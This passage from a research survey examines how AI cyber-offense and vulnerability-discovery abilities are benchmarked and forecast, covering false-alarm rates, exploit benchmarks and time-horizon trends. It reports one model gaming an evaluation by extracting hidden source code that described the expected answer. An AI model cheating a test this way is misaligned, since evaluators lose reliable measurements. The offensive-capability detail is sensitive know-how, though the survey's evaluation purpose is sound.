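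Fort's reply was that a complete system, with further checks around the model, has to remove these false alarms. He also acknowledged that showing models the right function gives an upper bound on what they would achieve unaided. AISLE then published a simple scanner that reads every file in a project and reviews each suspicion several times. On the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, which is 1,653 lines long, the three models that appear in both experiments did as follows:

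| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: repaired version passed | Whole file with scanner: flaw found | Whole file with scanner: repaired version passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the repaired code much less often. Two models found the flaw less often, either because they had more code to read or because the extra checks rejected correct suspicions.

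AISLE also ran the scanner with the inexpensive GPT-5.4-nano on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. The company reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs, at least one of which a maintainer confirmed. A cheap model can thus contribute to real discoveries when it scans a whole codebase. But people and other AI tools sorted its findings, and AISLE, which sells vulnerability scanners, wrote the prompts to target the kinds of flaw it expected. The company says this simple scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws its main system has found.

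An outside test found the same strengths and a bigger problem with false alarms. The researcher clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. Both missed the known flaw at first. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of that file with Gemma 4 31B, it found the flaw 17 times out of 17, so a single run would have been badly misleading. But in the first run, Gemma had marked 30 other findings as valid, and only one was a real defect. An extra stage, which asked whether an attacker could reach the code, cut the 30 to 5. (clearbluejar sells a course on building such systems.)

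Epoch AI cites AISLE's claim in arguing that earlier models were already good at discovery, but the single-function experiment supports this only for recognition. When a cheap model reads everything, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Suppose a model reads 10,000 files, 10 of which contain a flaw. It recognizes 70% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound files, so it reports 7 real flaws and about 500 false ones. Perfect recognition would add only 3 real flaws. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would remove about 450 false reports. A recognition benchmark with few or no sound examples can't measure the quantity that decides whether the scan is useful. (The same applies to HoF-Bench's detection score, since every task includes a file with a flaw.)

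### Benchmarks that include the search

In VLoc Bench, Priyanshu and colleagues first ask an agent to locate a flaw, then give it the repaired version of the same project, where it should report nothing. GPT-5.5, the best at locating flaws, correctly reported nothing for only 28% of the repaired projects. Antares-1B did so for fewer than 1%.

The rank correlation between locating flaws and avoiding false alarms, calculated from the published scores of all 27 models, is about −0.85. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how readily they report any flaw. Some reports counted as false alarms could be correct, because a project can contain a second flaw of the same type. Models that give up also get credit for avoiding false alarms.

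The low scores for locating flaws partly reflect the test's tight limits. An agent has 15 commands, can't run the software, and gets credit only for naming files that the eventual fix changed. In exchange, the test is cheap and needs little containment. Running all 500 tasks with GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting cost $141.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) lets the agent run code and gives it an hour. Its 250 tasks are real projects with newly planted flaws, and 150 of them are kept private. The agent receives a description of the system and the threats it faces, but not the type, location or number of flaws. It must repair the project so that prepared attacks fail and normal functions still work. The tasks exercise almost every step of a vulnerability search. The planted flaws cover 185 types, so the benchmark extends well beyond the memory errors in CyberGym-E2E.

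Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.1% of tasks at pass@1 and 79.2% at pass@4. These scores are much higher than those on VLoc Bench, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Planted flaws may not fit the surrounding code, and a model that has memorized the original project might detect the changed lines. The score also depends on repair, so an agent that finds a flaw but fixes it badly gets no credit.

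The ranking is hard to reconcile with other evidence about discovery. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged to have Critical capability, came fourth with 64.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.6% at about four cents an attempt. Cheap models might really be that close to Astra at finding flaws, or the planted flaws might be too easy to show the difference. Refusals might also have lowered some scores, because CWE-bench counts them as failures. Running CWE-bench's agents on dfbench, which uses natural flaws, would help decide between these explanations.

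Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues emphasize that different agents lead on different classes of weakness, but this is weak evidence of specialized skills. The top four agents are within three points of each other overall and each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so the leader would often change by chance alone. The eleven agents even rank somewhat differently on the public and private tasks, with a correlation of 0.82, although Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built both sets in the same way.

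### Answering security questions

Security quizzes are the easiest tests to run and the least like an actual search for vulnerabilities. They test knowledge of common flaws, which helps an agent guess what might be wrong with a program, and sometimes the ability to judge how serious a flaw is. Most questions are multiple-choice, so they don't require the model to find, trace or trigger a flaw in a real program.

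*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared quiz scores with performance on practical exercises. In its attack-and-defence contests, each side protects its own computer while trying to break into its opponent's. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and CyberMetric is a quiz.

| Model | CyberMetric | Cybench | Attack-and-defence: won, tied, lost |
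|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 31% | 25%, 45%, 30% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% | No result |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B score about the same on this measure of knowledge, but GPT-5 lost a fifth of its contests and Qwen3-32B lost all of its own. The contest figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5 competed on ten machines and Qwen3-32B competed on two, using a different harness. On Cybench, which allows a fairer comparison, GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many tasks.

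Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that security knowledge does not imply the ability to attack and defend. Their results support the claim that knowledge isn't sufficient, but don't show that it is unimportant, because the four quiz scores span only two points, too narrow a range to reveal much correlation. All four models date from 2025, and Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for the company that makes alias0 and alias1. Contests also reward exploitation and quick repairs, so even a close match between quiz scores and contest results would not establish that quiz scores are related to vulnerability discovery.

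Harder quizzes keep models from reaching near-perfect scores, but they may not measure the skills needed to find vulnerabilities. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) collects questions from professional certification exams. Leading models were close to perfect on general security questions, but the best score on questions about one vendor's security products was 62.4%. On questions about an industrial security standard, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 81%, reached the 80% that professionals typically need to pass, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower. These questions are hard because they concern product settings and formal terminology, which are of little use for finding an unknown flaw in source code. Many also came from websites where people share exam questions, so models may have seen the answers in training.

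An evaluator who already has a good measure of general ability should expect little new information from more quizzes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined the scores of ten models on 23 tasks from cybersecurity benchmarks, including the quiz CTIBench. Most tasks separated strong models from weak ones along a single dimension rather than measuring distinct security skills. The more similar two tasks were in content, the more similarly they ranked the models (a correlation of 0.52), so the subject of a task has some effect. But ten models are too few to show whether that effect reflects a factor specific to cybersecurity.

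## Reasoning and long tool-using work as surrogates

A model can pass a security quiz largely from memory. Hard mathematics and long command-line tasks require more than recall, and neither has to involve attacking anything.

### What mathematics and science problems leave out

Vulnerability discovery, like checking a mathematical proof, can depend on noticing a missing case. Finding the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, for example, meant questioning whether a seemingly impossible condition could occur.

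But a mathematics problem gives the solver everything needed except some general knowledge, while an agent looking for a flaw has to search a large, unfamiliar codebase that is nearly all irrelevant. The agent can also run the program, see what happens and revise its ideas, whereas the solver usually gets no feedback before answering. A reasoning test can therefore underrate an agent as well as overrate it, because quick experiments sometimes make up for weak reasoning.

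An exam question also has an answer, and the solver knows it does, whereas someone auditing curl doesn't know whether any vulnerabilities are left to find. Exams reward a model for always giving an answer. In a vulnerability search, this habit produces false reports, which may be why GPT-5.5 did so badly on VLoc Bench's repaired projects. Test designers could mix in unsolvable problems and give credit for recognizing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built around difficult or impossible tasks, but the test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorized target, not whether it can tell that a task is impossible. Open research problems come closer to a real search because nobody knows beforehand whether a proof exists.

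Some reasoning tests are already too close to saturation to give useful warnings about frontier models. Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Every new frontier model would cross a warning threshold set on either test.

A composite score solves part of this problem. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts 41 benchmarks on one scale, using results from models tested on several of them to work out how hard each one is. New benchmarks can then extend the scale as old ones top out. However, a high score doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

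### Agents at a command line

Agent benchmarks restore feedback from the environment. In Terminal-Bench, an agent runs programs and reads error messages, as it would when compiling unfamiliar software to confirm a suspected flaw. Other tests use longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes Epoch AI's report that Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that Epoch AI believes would take a human engineer weeks. This ability to complete long tasks fits Opus 4.6's record in vulnerability discovery much better than its record in exploit development, though that is only one model.

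Most of these tasks end in an automatic check, and models do worse on tasks without one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

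Only some parts of vulnerability discovery can be checked automatically. A sanitizer can check for a memory error, but nothing similar checks the choice of where to look, the severity rating or the decision to give up. Logic flaws also lack an automatic check, so scores on agent benchmarks probably track the discovery of memory errors better than the discovery of logic flaws.

An agent can also pass a software test by attacking it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, and it detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such a run is a failure or a nuisance when measuring software engineering, but simply scoring it as zero discards evidence of the ability to discover vulnerabilities, because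 the model found a weakness in its surroundings that nobody had pointed out.

### How to measure a time horizon

Percentage scores on different agent benchmarks are hard to compare because easier tasks produce higher scores. METR addresses this with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a chosen reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, with estimates for the remainder. It runs each model six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

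P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how sharply success falls with each doubling of t. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39/b)

If h is 2 hours and b is 0.6, the model should succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of 10-hour ones. The two levels therefore can't serve as separate measurements. METR (2026) notes that a model that improves only on very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because its curve gets flatter.

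Comparing time horizons also requires checking the reliability level each one uses. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes on security tasks at 80% reliability, while METR gave it about 2 hours on software tasks at 50%. Much of that gap comes from the different reliability levels.

METR's human task times are less reliable than its time horizon trend. Its average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

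Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI's 16-minute horizon for Sonnet 4.5 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range. If security tasks follow the same pattern, some of the rapid growth in AISI's horizons could come from models moving through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

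Vulnerability discovery is hard to place on this scale. Nobody can time an expert finding an unknown flaw, and the human time for the OpenBSD flaw is undefined, since everyone who looked for 27 years missed it. METR also excludes work that divides into independent pieces, such as searching a very large amount of material for one item, because many people or model runs could share it. Much of a vulnerability search can be divided this way, since separate runs can check separate files. A horizon measures how deep a single line of work a model can sustain. That depth matters for a flaw that depends on several distant pieces of code, but a model with a short horizon could still find many shallow flaws across a large project.

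### Why matching trends prove little

AISI applied METR's method to its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in which a model identifies and exploits weaknesses. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months for software. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months, which would have suggested that security ability was growing about half as fast as software ability.

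*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) provides another estimate for security. This solo project used five security benchmarks and found that task length horizons doubled about every 5 months. Peters then formed Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and worked with ten security professionals on a larger study. That study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

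METR's estimates vary as well. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks changed. That drop of about 1.1 months is more than twice the gap between AISI's estimates of 4.7 and 4.2 months. After METR's latest update, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gave a doubling time of 3.6 months and put Astra's horizon at about a working week.

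| Tasks | Period | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, security, November 2025 estimate | Not given | 8 |
| AISI, security, February 2026 estimate | Since late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Lyptus, security | Since 2019 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus, security | Since 2024 | 5.7 |
| METR, software, as derived by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 |
| METR, software, enlarged suite | Since 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR, software, enlarged suite | Since 2024 | 2.9 |

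The two trends match in some pairs of rows and differ in others, so a selective comparison could support either conclusion. Some of the rows also use different reliability levels.

Similar rates also turn up where nobody would suspect a special connection. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling roughly every 5 months on an unrelated benchmark, using a language model's guesses of how long people would take. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, at different absolute levels. If horizons double every few months on most things that AI companies work on, the fact that they do so for both software and security is weak evidence of a shared skill. (The pace isn't universal. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that when models must answer without writing out any reasoning, their horizon is about three minutes and doubles roughly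 once a year.)

METR's "software" trend is partly a security trend, since its suite includes cybersecurity tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one range of task lengths with a large influence on recent results contained only 14 tasks, most of them capture-the-flag or machine-learning tasks. To test whether software scores predict security scores, an evaluator would first have to remove the security tasks from the suite.

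Even two perfectly parallel trends, measured on separate tasks, could be useless for comparing models. Suppose two companies each release a model every four months, and company X concentrates on software while company Y concentrates on security:

| Release | X: software | X: security | Y: software | Y: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| May | 4 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours |
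| September | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

The best software horizon and the best security horizon both double every four months, but at every release the model that is better at software is worse at security. If this pattern continues for six releases, the correlation between the two horizons (on a logarithmic scale) reaches 0.84, yet anyone who uses the software score to choose the better model for security will still choose the wrong one every time.

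Results from real models hint at this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had almost the same horizon on Lyptus's security tasks, 3.2 and 3.1 hours, according to Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452*. On METR's software tasks, their horizons were about 12 and 6 hours. That twofold difference could be noise, because METR's intervals are wide. For example, Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

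Mythos Preview far exceeded AISI's trend for security, while adding it to METR's software data only shortened the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. The model may have improved more at security than at software. But METR warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a large jump in software ability might not have shown up, and a single extra model rarely moves a fitted line very far.

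Settling this would require measuring many models' horizons on both kinds of task and adjusting the correlation for release date. The trend itself has some value as an early warning about the next generation, but it is a poor guide to sudden changes. AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest cyber range, while Astra solved it in every completed run.

### A test of prediction from general ability

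A forecast can use a measure of general ability rather than only extending a trend line. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this, tested them on past data, and then used one to predict security scores.

Their preferred kind of method has two steps. A straight line predicts general ability from release date, and an S-shaped curve, σ, which stays between 0 and 1, converts ability into a benchmark score:

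ability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

They fitted the first step only to the models that were the best of their time, and the second to all models. They tried two measures of ability: the first principal component of a set of benchmarks, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks of mathematics, science, general reasoning and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date, fitted the curves to the earlier ones and predicted the later ones, moving forward through three such splits. They left the benchmark they were predicting out of the principal component. The typical error (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) was:

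| Prediction of a benchmark score from | Error |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

A model's results on the other benchmarks predicted its score to within about 7 percentage points, while its release date alone predicted it to within about 15. This is decent evidence that general ability helps predict the score beyond what a model's age does. The comparison puts release date at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the 38 models include weaker ones, and a small model can come out after a much better large one.

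For the best models only, predicting from release date through the principal component gave an error of 0.082, compared with 0.095 through Elo and 0.125 for a direct prediction. All three methods start from the release date alone, so the improvement can't come from information about the individual model.

None of the six benchmarks in this test involves agents or security. Pimpale and colleagues still used the Elo route to forecast scores on Cybench. They ran 17 models on Cybench with a simple harness and predicted that the best agents would solve 55% of the tasks in January 2026, or 66% with more effort on the harness. They expected scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

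Later scores depended greatly on who ran the test. GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 28% of Cybench in Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' comparison, about half the lower forecast. But on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released three months later, scored 49 points higher than GPT-5. If Cybench scores rose similarly, the best agents had already passed 66% by January. In Pimpale and colleagues' simple-harness forecast, a smaller rise, from 55% to 90%, took 17 months.

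Pimpale and colleagues had thought their forecast might be too low, because they fitted it mostly to models from before developers trained them to reason at length and did not account for larger budgets. An Elo rating would also miss gains from targeted training. *How to game the METR plot* notes that OpenAI was explicit about training its Codex models for security and machine-learning tasks, and people comparing chat answers would hardly notice that kind of improvement.

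### How much the harness and the budget contribute

With Pimpale and colleagues' harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the software-repair benchmark. With the best public harness, the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a score of 54% for January 2026 with a simple harness, so a better harness had already raised a 2024 model's score above what they expected from over a year of new models.

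METR saw much smaller effects. When it ran the same tasks on five models in AISI's testing software instead of its own older software, Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 to 270 minutes and Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, both well within the margins of error. It also found no significant difference when it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The SWE-bench effect was probably larger because of what the better harness added. Pimpale and colleagues write that top harnesses often use extra computing and prompts tailored to the benchmark, neither of which comes with a plain change of testing software. Evaluators should worry less about which general-purpose harness to use than about comparing a tuned harness with an untuned one.

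Token budgets can matter just as much. AISI limits each task in its narrow suite to 2.5 million tokens, though it has allowed up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because fitting the curve requires some failures to locate the point where success drops to 80%. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. It probably understates the newest models most, since AISI finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens, so the true doubling time could be shorter than measured.

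Lyptus's study shows how large this effect can be. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. Part of that gain came from the second try itself, which would have raised the horizon somewhat even at 2 million tokens. The researchers would have had to rerun the failures at 2 million tokens as well to separate the effect of the second try from that of the larger budget.

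Absolute horizons are therefore hard to compare across studies. In Peters's first study, which used single attempts, the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes. At Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, ten months of progress would have raised that to about 20 minutes, yet Lyptus measured 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. The newest models were somewhat ahead of the trend, but most of the tenfold difference must come from differences in the tasks, the human times and the testing set-up.

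An evaluator who uses such scores as a surrogate has to test the new model with the same harness and budget as the reference models used to fit the relation between score and target capability. The rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours equals about ten months of growth at Lyptus's rate, so an evaluator who fitted the relation at 2 million tokens and tested the next model at 10 million could record ten months of progress that had not happened.

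## Security tasks as surrogates

Most security benchmarks give the agent part of what it would have to work out in a real search for vulnerabilities, even though they seem like natural surrogates because the agent has to attack something. The table orders five well-known benchmarks roughly from the least help to the most.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What earns credit | Steps of a real search it skips |
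|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 capture-the-flag tasks | A small puzzle that has a solution | Recovering the hidden string | Choosing where to look in a large codebase, judging severity, deciding when to give up |
| CVE-Bench: 40 web applications | A running application with a known, exploitable flaw | Achieving any of eight kinds of unauthorized result | Judging severity, deciding when to give up and, in OpenAI's version, reading source code |
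| CyberGym: 1,507 flaws | The source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one | Most of choosing where to look, suspecting a flaw, judging severity |
| ExploitBench: 41 flaws | The source code, a description and the repair | Up to 16 rungs, from reaching the repaired code to running the attacker's own | Finding the flaw, though not triggering it |
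| ExploitGym: 898 flaws | The source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorized code by means of that flaw | Everything up to and including confirmation |

### Puzzles and web applications

Cybench takes its puzzles from four professional-level competitions, and the hardest took human teams nearly 25 hours. According to AI World, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 17% of them, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them with 30 tries at each, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on the first try. The Mythos Preview result came in April 2026, at the start of the period in which Pimpale and colleagues had expected scores to reach 90%.

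CVE-Bench saturated too. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that early agents exploited at most 13% of CVE-Bench's applications. OpenAI, which has since retired the test, ran 34 of the 40 applications and withheld the source code and the description of the flaw. The agent had to find the weakness by probing the running application, which is closer to discovery than working from a description. But a high score doesn't show whether the agent can trace a value through half a million lines of C.

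Web attacks themselves are far from solved. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* describes 100 private web and API tasks. The agent gets no source code or hints and must complete four stages to get credit. As of late November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 12, although it beats Opus 5 on ExploitGym by 30.3% to 22.0%. Refusals might explain the reversal, because OpenAI ran Sol on ExploitGym without its production safeguards.

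### Why a guaranteed flaw matters

Every capture-the-flag task has a solution, and an agent can rely on that to find the flaw by elimination. If a puzzle has five functions and the agent rules out four, the flaw must be in the fifth. This reasoning fails on real software such as curl, where ruling out four functions shows nothing about a fifth because there may be no flaw to find.

The guarantee that a puzzle contains a flaw also means an agent should keep searching until it has the string. Suppose instead that only one program in ten contains a flaw, and that an agent's search would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the program has a flaw falls to about 2%, so the agent should probably move on. In a puzzle, the chance would still be 100%. The string also proves success, so a wrong idea only wastes time and never leads to a false report.

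*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) doesn't guarantee that every task is solvable. Its agents know that a flaw exists but not whether it can be exploited, and its developers estimate that 30–40% of the flaws can't be. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, out of two hours allowed, and exploited 7 flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and exploited 15. Many of Opus 4.7's judgements may have been right, but giving up too easily is a plausible reason why it did worse than the older model. Agents would have less reason to give up on a test in which every task is solvable.

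Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on both kinds of test. On well-defined tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. On FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaw and no prepared route, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34. The lack of a guaranteed flaw can't explain all of the wider gap, because Astra could not score higher on the first test and the FrontierCyber targets are also harder. (FrontierCyber's difficulty labels may not mean much for AI models, since Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard.) A cleaner experiment would run the same puzzles twice, the second time mixing in sound programs and telling the agent that some programs contain no flaw.

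### Reproducing a described flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels of help. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the source code and may report any flaw, so this level could have served as a discovery benchmark. The main mode adds a description of the flaw. The next level adds a record of the crash, and the easiest also adds the repair.

The benchmark's main mode avoids open-ended search because measuring it takes so much agent time. Fuzzing researchers recommend 30 runs of 24 hours for each target, since results depend so much on chance. For 1,507 tasks, that would take more than a million hours.

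The description has a median length of only 24 words, but it usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. For the address book, it might read "`load_name` accepts a name that leaves no room for the final zero". The agent would still have to build a valid contact file with a 32-byte name, but it would not first have to suspect that `load_name` had a flaw.

In 2025, the best agent reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. Three models specialized for software repair each reproduced under 2%, another sign that training for repair does not necessarily transfer to security. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Tech Jacks Solutions puts Mythos Preview at 83.1% and warns against comparing results on the full set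 with those on a 300-task subset.

Some agents in the original study discovered flaws by accident. If an input also crashes the repaired program, the agent has found either a different flaw or an incomplete repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced such an input in 2.2% of tasks, and across all the experiments such inputs led to the discovery of 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current software. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses, a general coding harness was the best at reproducing the described flaw, but two harnesses built for capture-the-flag tasks were better at triggering other flaws. The rates for other flaws were all below 3%, so this is only weak evidence that tuning a harness for the surrogate could make it worse at the target capability.

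### Building exploits

ExploitBench and ExploitGym start with flaws that have already been found, which is the point where a discovery benchmark would end. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which confines many memory errors to an isolated area called a sandbox. An agent gets credit for each stage it reaches, so the results show where it got stuck. Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The table gives the number of flaws on which each of five models reached each stage.

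| Model | Reached the repaired code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained some control beyond it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Triggering the flaw is the stage most like discovery, and there Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27. Most of the gap between the two models comes from later stages, which aren't needed to find flaws. An evaluator using ExploitBench as a surrogate for discovery should therefore look at the triggering stage separately. Even that stage is easier than discovery, because the repair shows the agent which lines were wrong.

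Changes to the harness raised some models' results and lowered others'. When the harness reminded agents to submit their work or keep going, GPT-5.5 went from gaining some control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview went from running its own code on 18 flaws to 16. Choosing a harness because it suits one model may therefore lead to incorrect rankings of the others.

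ExploitGym covers more software, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorized code, and a second AI agent checks that it used the assigned flaw. The main test switches off standard protections, such as placing code at unpredictable memory addresses. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview's 157 exploits fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21. The harder setting separated the models more clearly, but it also moved the test further from measuring discovery.

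OpenAI now uses a revised set of 869 tasks that keeps the agent offline. As of September 2026, OpenAI had reported 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI's index of about fifteen security benchmarks, the Cyber-ECI, adapts the method behind its general Capabilities Index. In essence, the method fits

score = maximum × σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

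where σ is again an S-shaped curve. Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model with only a Cybench score and a model with only an ExploitGym score can share the scale as long as enough other models link the two tests. The maximum allows for tasks nobody could solve. With ExploitGym's maximum set at 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 exploits count as 27% rather than 17%. Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

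Nearly all the benchmarks require an attack, including several sets of capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. One tests defence by having models write rules that detect intrusions, and another only has them translate English into command-line instructions. SCONE-Bench comes closest to testing discovery. Agents get the code of 405 smart contracts (programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain) and have to find the flaws themselves, but they score only if they exploit what they find. A model that could find every flaw but not exploit them would get almost no credit on the benchmarks in the index.

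Mythos Preview reached its score about 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) before the trend since early 2025 would have. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5).

Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. Cybench and CyberGym could add little because the model's scores on them were already near the maximum. According to Anthropic, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it was released. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared about a month later, but nobody had yet published an equally difficult test of discovery. The index could therefore show a jump in exploit development much more easily than a jump in discovery.

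### Did discovery jump as well?

Mythos Preview is the best available test of whether exploit scores can serve as a surrogate for vulnerability discovery. If the two abilities improve together, a model 7 months ahead on exploitation should also be well ahead on discovery.

The field evidence is hard to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities on the public record rose steeply, but so did spending on finding them. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. AWS called it better than earlier models. Palo Alto Networks reported completing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's. All three companies had free credits from Anthropic, and none published a comparison at a fixed budget. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages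 over earlier ones were probably fewer false positives and better judgement of severity.

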